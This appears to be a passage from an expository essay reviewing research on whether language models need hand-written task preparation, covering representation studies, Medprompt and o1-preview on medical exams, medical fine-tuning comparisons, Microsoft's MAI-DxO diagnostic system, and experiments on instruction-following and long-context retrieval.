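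These networks are small and were trained only on orbits, so their training did little to favour a representation that would suit many tasks. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models can presumably state Newton's law, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied. If so, naming the quantity in the prompt might have been enough to correct the predictions, as the relocation view would suggest, but the test did not include such a prompt. It also covered only five solar systems.

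### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows how much two networks can differ internally when their outputs are the same. Each network in the study draws one picture by taking a position and returning the colour there. Each internal unit also has a value at every position, so the researchers could display it as a picture too.

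One of the networks, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues took a network with an equivalent structure and random weights and trained it in the usual way to copy the skull, and the two pictures looked identical.

The Picbreeder network had symmetrical patterns in its early layers, and individual units corresponded to parts such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth wider or make the skull wink. The trained network represented the two sides of the skull as symmetrical only in its final layer, and changing its weights distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

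Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network represents one thing in several disconnected places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. Fracture resembles the case Bylander and Chandrasekaran described, in which an engineer writes separate rules for diagnosis and prediction. Fracture could also limit later learning. If a model has one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, improving the first does not help the second.

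The skull is a counterexample to the idea that successful training automatically produces a simple, shared representation. But each of these networks had to draw only one picture. A language model trains on a huge variety of text, and according to Huh and his colleagues, that variety pushes models towards shared representations. A result from such small networks cannot show how common fracture is in large ones.

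For language models, Kumar and colleagues offer hints from behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but when asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten instead of nine all three times. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different mechanisms for the two sums, although the animal words could have caused the same mistake by disturbing a shared mechanism.

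Haiku uses the same addition feature in sums, tables and journal references, which suggests that later models reuse at least some of their arithmetic mechanisms across tasks. Kumar and colleagues expect behavioural signs of fracture to fade as models grow, but warn that the fracture itself may remain. Researchers could detect it by changing the mechanism for one kind of sum and finding that another kind is unaffected.

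## Whether working systems still need knowledge prepared by hand for each task

The simplest way to find out whether a system needs hand-written preparation is to remove the preparation and see whether the system does worse. A developer can do this without knowing how the model stores facts. Medicine is a good field for such tests because licensing exams supply thousands of questions with known answers and several groups have built specialized medical models.

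A drop in performance is not always evidence for the interaction problem, however, because hand-written text can do three different jobs. In a hospital that uses a language model to help choose antibiotics, the text might supply:

- facts the model lacks, such as which bacteria on the local wards have become resistant this year
- local preferences it could not know, such as a policy of trying the cheapest suitable drug first
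- guidance on using what it already knows, such as a reminder to ask about alcohol before naming the likely organism.

An experienced doctor new to the hospital would also need the resistance figures and the policy. Only the need for the reminder suggests that the model has knowledge it cannot apply to this task without help, as the interaction problem predicts. If staff had to rewrite the same resistance figures for every new task, the rewriting, but not the figures themselves, would also count as guidance.

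### A general model with a better prompt

In 2023, many researchers assumed that a general model could not match a specialist model without intensive training in the subject. Google had given its medical model, Med-PaLM 2, extra training on medical questions and prompted it with worked examples by clinicians. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tried to beat Med-PaLM 2 using OpenAI's GPT-4, without changing GPT-4's weights.

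Their method, Medprompt, starts by building a store of worked examples:

1. Take practice questions with known answers and compute an embedding for each one, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Have GPT-4 reason through each question and choose an answer.
3. Keep the question and the reasoning if the answer is right, and discard both if it is wrong.

It then handles each new question as follows:

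1. Compute the new question's embedding and find the five most similar questions in the store.
2. Put those five questions, with GPT-4's reasoning and answers, in front of the new question.
3. Shuffle the new question's answer options and let GPT-4 reason and answer.
4. Repeat the last step until there are five answers, and choose the most common one.

The measure of similarity between a stored question q and a new question Q, with embeddings v_q and v_Q, is

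similarity = (v_q · v_Q) / (|v_q| |v_Q|).

The shuffling is there because GPT-4 tended to favour options in certain positions, whatever they contained.

GPT-4 scored 90.2% with Medprompt and 81.4% with five fixed examples on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5%, and GPT-4 with Medprompt matched or beat it on the study's other eight tests. Generated reasoning added 3.4 points on MedQA, while worked examples and shuffled voting added 2.2 points each, although these figures depend on the order in which the researchers added Medprompt's parts.

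GPT-4's error rate on MedQA fell from 18.6% to 9.8%, so the simpler prompt had left much of its ability unused. This favours the relocation view, but no medical expert had to prepare the prompt. When Nori and colleagues gave GPT-4 the reasoning that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2, it scored 83.8%, compared with 86.9% using reasoning it had written itself. (Neither figure includes voting.)

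The procedure also worked outside medicine. On eight tests in nursing and in subjects such as law, accounting and philosophy, it raised GPT-4's score by an average of 7.3 points over simply asking the question, compared with 7.1 points in medicine. Each task still needed a set of practice questions with correct answers, which are available for exams but not for many real jobs.

Some of the gain may also have come from facts in the stored examples. A stored question about chest muscles could contain what GPT-4 needed to answer a new question about ribs. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning, but the official answers determined which reasoning was stored, so the examples contained information that GPT-4 could not have guaranteed on its own.

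### When the model reasons without being told to

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, after training it to think before it answers. Two months later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, gave it the same kinds of medical question with a plain prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Test | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-4 with Medprompt | o1-preview, plain prompt |
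|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81.4 | 90.2 | 96.0 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 72.4 | 79.1 | 83.9 |
| College medicine | 76.9 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Medical genetics | 92.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| Clinical knowledge | 86.4 | 95.8 | 93.6 |

Both the model and the prompt had changed, so the table cannot separate the gains from thinking and from better knowledge. Experiments that added parts of Medprompt to o1-preview are more informative. Adding five worked examples significantly lowered its score on MedQA, and examples had no effect or did harm on most of the other benchmarks. Describing the medical task in more detail helped slightly. Voting over several runs with shuffled answer options improved the score on every benchmark.

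Choosing examples, the part of the preparation that had been specific to each task, had thus become useless or harmful. Voting works the same way for any multiple-choice exam and doesn't require anyone who knows the subject. Telling o1-preview to take as much time as it needed made it reason for longer and usually improved its answers. That instruction is still guidance, but it is general enough that a developer could write it once and use it for every task.

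Extra computation replaced some of the preparation. GPT-4o, a cheaper model, scored 88% on the whole of MedQA for about $5 when given a few examples. With Medprompt it scored 92% for about $50, and a vote among five runs of o1-preview scored 96% for about $500. A developer with a small budget could therefore still have good reason to prepare prompts. The original Medprompt, which used an older and more expensive version of GPT-4, cost more than a single run of o1-preview and scored lower.

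Nori and colleagues also tested the models on 275 questions, in the original Japanese, from a licensing exam held in Japan after the cutoff date of o1-preview's training data. With a plain prompt, o1-preview scored 98.2%, and GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 92.7%. Since o1-preview could not have memorized these questions, its score is good evidence that it could apply its medical knowledge to new questions without preparation. All these tests were multiple-choice, though, and o1-preview's score on MedQA may already have been near the highest possible, because some MedQA questions contain errors.

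### Medical training and the choice of prompt

Another way to prepare a model for medicine is to continue its pretraining on medical text. Developers have done this with many models with public weights, mostly using articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and have usually reported improvements. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven such language models with the general models they were built from. Each pair differed only in the medical training.

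For each model and test, they combined 11 prompt formats with ten sets of three worked examples, tried all 110 combinations on practice questions, and used the best one on the real test. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times to check whether any difference between the two models could be due to chance. The medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, with no significant difference in the rest.

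Without worked examples, the medical models won 9.4% of comparisons under these rules. When Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any difference as a win, the figure rose to 70.5%. Because they made both changes together, the increase can't be attributed to the prompt alone.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, separates them. In one comparison, the statistical test stayed the same and only the choice of prompt changed. When each model had its own best prompt, the medical model Clinical-Camel beat its general counterpart on none of 11 tests and lost on four. When both used Clinical-Camel's best prompt, it won on six and lost on none. On one of these tests, apart from the worked examples, the two prompts differed mainly in the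 symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer".

These results show that the general models already had most of the medical knowledge the exams required, perhaps because their original training text included PubMed articles. They also show that an unsuitable prompt can hide that knowledge, at least in models of this age and size (none had more than 70 billion weights). Finding suitable prompts took little human labour because a program did the search. But the program had to search separately for each model and test, and it needed practice questions with known answers, as Medprompt did.

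The extended study added questions about doctors' notes, which differ from journal articles in their jargon, grammar and layout. Without worked examples, Clinical-Camel beat its general counterpart on seven of eight such tests. Medical training may explain these wins, but the general model had never been trained to follow instructions and may have failed to give usable answers. With worked examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel did not beat the general model on any of the three tests that had room for them.

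Medical training had a small lasting benefit. After Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions, the medical ones scored an average of 1.6 percentage points higher on exam-style tests. On the doctors' notes, about nine in ten comparisons were ties. The inheritance view would predict that knowledge from articles helps with exams but not with notes. A simpler explanation for the difference is that the notes tests required less of that knowledge, since four of the eight only required deciding whether a note showed that the patient had a particular condition, such as asthma or diabetes.

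### A designed procedure for diagnosis

Exam questions provide all the relevant information at once, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft built a system called MAI-DxO for this harder task and published a study of it in *Science* on 22 October 2026.

The study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department cases. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system started with only the patient's initial complaint, then chose questions and tests. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the difficult cases, compared with 36.1% for general physicians with reference materials. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The tests it chose would have cost between a third and a half as much as those the physicians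 chose.

MAI-DxO runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 without the kind of medical rules that MYCIN needed, but people designed how it works. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) describes several AI agents that simulate a panel of physicians, challenge each other's conclusions, and revise a list of possible diagnoses as results come in. An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), says that Microsoft's researchers designed the system with physicians.

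The comparison with doctors cannot show how much this design contributed, because the doctors had neither GPT-5's knowledge nor the panel. The 2025 paper has a more useful comparison, with OpenAI's o3 model working alone:

| System | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost of tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, more accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

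The designed procedure was about seven percentage points more accurate and cost slightly less. It could also match o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost. It raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies. These gains are some of the best evidence in medicine that models benefit from guidance on using what they already know.

Two things weaken that evidence. Part of the saving may reflect a preference about how much to spend for a little more certainty, which is for the hospital to decide. A panel of agents also uses more computation than a single model, and the published costs cover medical tests but not computing. A fairer comparison would give a single model as much computation as the whole panel and the same instruction to save money. A later model could also make much of the panel unnecessary, as o1-preview did with much of Medprompt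 within a year.

The design also resembles Chandrasekaran's generic tasks, except that nobody had to write the domain knowledge. Microsoft's team wrote a procedure for diagnosis, and the model supplied the knowledge for every disease in 629 cases. The team's work therefore depended on the type of task but did not grow with the number of diseases. A system for teaching students would probably need a different procedure but could use the same model.

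The results come from simulated cases, and the physicians worked from case records instead of meeting patients. Microsoft plans to test the system at a hospital in Boston, where local rules and preferences will matter more than they did in the study.

### Rewording a medical question

A system that needs no hand preparation should also tolerate different ways of describing a patient. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested this by altering questions from MedMCQA, for example by replacing medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", or by rearranging the sentences. The models mostly handled simple synonyms and paraphrases, but often failed when the order changed or the prompt included misleading details.

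In one example, an elderly smoker had a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original description. It made the same diagnosis when the vocabulary changed, but ignored the instructions about output format. When the sentence structure changed, it diagnosed fluid in the lungs instead.

If a hospital had to rewrite patients' histories in a particular order before a model could use its knowledge, it would clearly face the interaction problem. But this study is weak evidence that hospitals face it in 2026. The models it tested included GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and BioBERT, which are all old. A program also chose the replacement terms by similarity, and one of the paper's examples replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. Replacements like this can change what the question means,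 so a different answer may be reasonable.

Alkaeed also cites earlier work in which researchers added distracting sentences to medical questions. Performance fell by 20% for a small Llama model and 38% for a Mistral model, while the stronger models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were more stable.

### Instructions for software agents

Software agents are language models that read a project's code, edit it and run tests. Developers often add a file of instructions to the project for the agent to read before it starts. They can also install skills written by other people.

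Such a file usually mixes all three kinds of text. The command that runs the project's tests is a fact the agent may lack, though the agent could often find it by reading the code. A rule that all new functions need comments in French is a preference. Advice to reproduce a bug before fixing it is guidance, and it probably appeared many times in a capable model's training data.

In the test that *mimeo* cites, most public skills brought no improvement, as the removal view would predict for skills that mostly contain general advice. Any skills that did help may have supplied facts about an unfamiliar tool, so they are not necessarily evidence for the relocation view.

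Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving an agent the same tasks with the full file, with only the file's facts and preferences, with only its general advice, and with no file. If the advice alone improved the results, that would be evidence for the interaction problem. They should also check how well the agent follows the project's preferences, since a test suite may pass even if the agent ignores a preference such as writing comments in French.

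### Too many instructions and too much context

Unnecessary instructions can also do harm if they make a model less likely to follow the useful ones. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured how well five models followed growing numbers of rules. The models had to write a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules, such as a word limit, a fixed closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. The table shows how often a model obeyed all of them:

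| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some decline is inevitable, because more rules give a model more chances to fail. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with ten, and its failures had been independent, it would have obeyed all 40 in 0.938⁴ = 77% of essays. The real figure was 24%, so the added rules made the others harder to follow, partly because a short essay has limited room for required words. A coding agent may be able to follow more instructions, because they rarely all apply to the same piece of text.

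The format of the rules made little consistent difference. Eliav wrote them as plain lines, continuous prose, a table and markdown. Using markdown instead of plain text usually changed the share of rules followed by less than three percentage points. Only Qwen 35B showed a clear difference between the two, and it did better with plain text. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception. With 40 rules, the share it followed was 18 percentage points lower for prose than for plain lines, and many of the affected responses contained scraps of the model's own checking instead of an essay.

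The share of rules followed also depended on whether they were in the system prompt, which developers use for standing instructions, or in the user's message. With 160 rules, putting them in the user's message raised the share by about seven points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by about nine for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A developer who changes models may therefore have to prepare the same instructions again for the same task. This extra work comes from differences between models, not from a link between knowledge and its use.

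A second experiment tested how well the models could find facts in a long prompt. Eliav invented 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, described them in the same four formats, and asked for details such as the name of a system's star. In collections of up to about 64,000 tokens, every model found at least 98% of the answers in every format. In larger collections, format sometimes mattered a great deal. At about 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 38% of the answers in plain text and 82–87% in the other formats. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 found 87% in plain text, its best format, and 67% in markdown or prose.

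Each of these figures comes from 20 questions asked three times, so small differences mean little. Many of the errors were refusals. With markdown at the greatest length, three-quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers were statements that it did not have enough information. The models never invented an answer when asked for a detail that was not in the text.

This experiment bears on the relevance reason but not on recall from the weights, because every fact was in the prompt. The figures suggest that the limit on how much text a model can use well is high. A hospital could put a few hundred pages of guidelines in every prompt and expect a model to find a simple fact in them, whether the task was prescribing or teaching. With a larger collection, the hospital would have to select what to include, but a program can do much of that by similarity, as Medprompt did with its worked examples.
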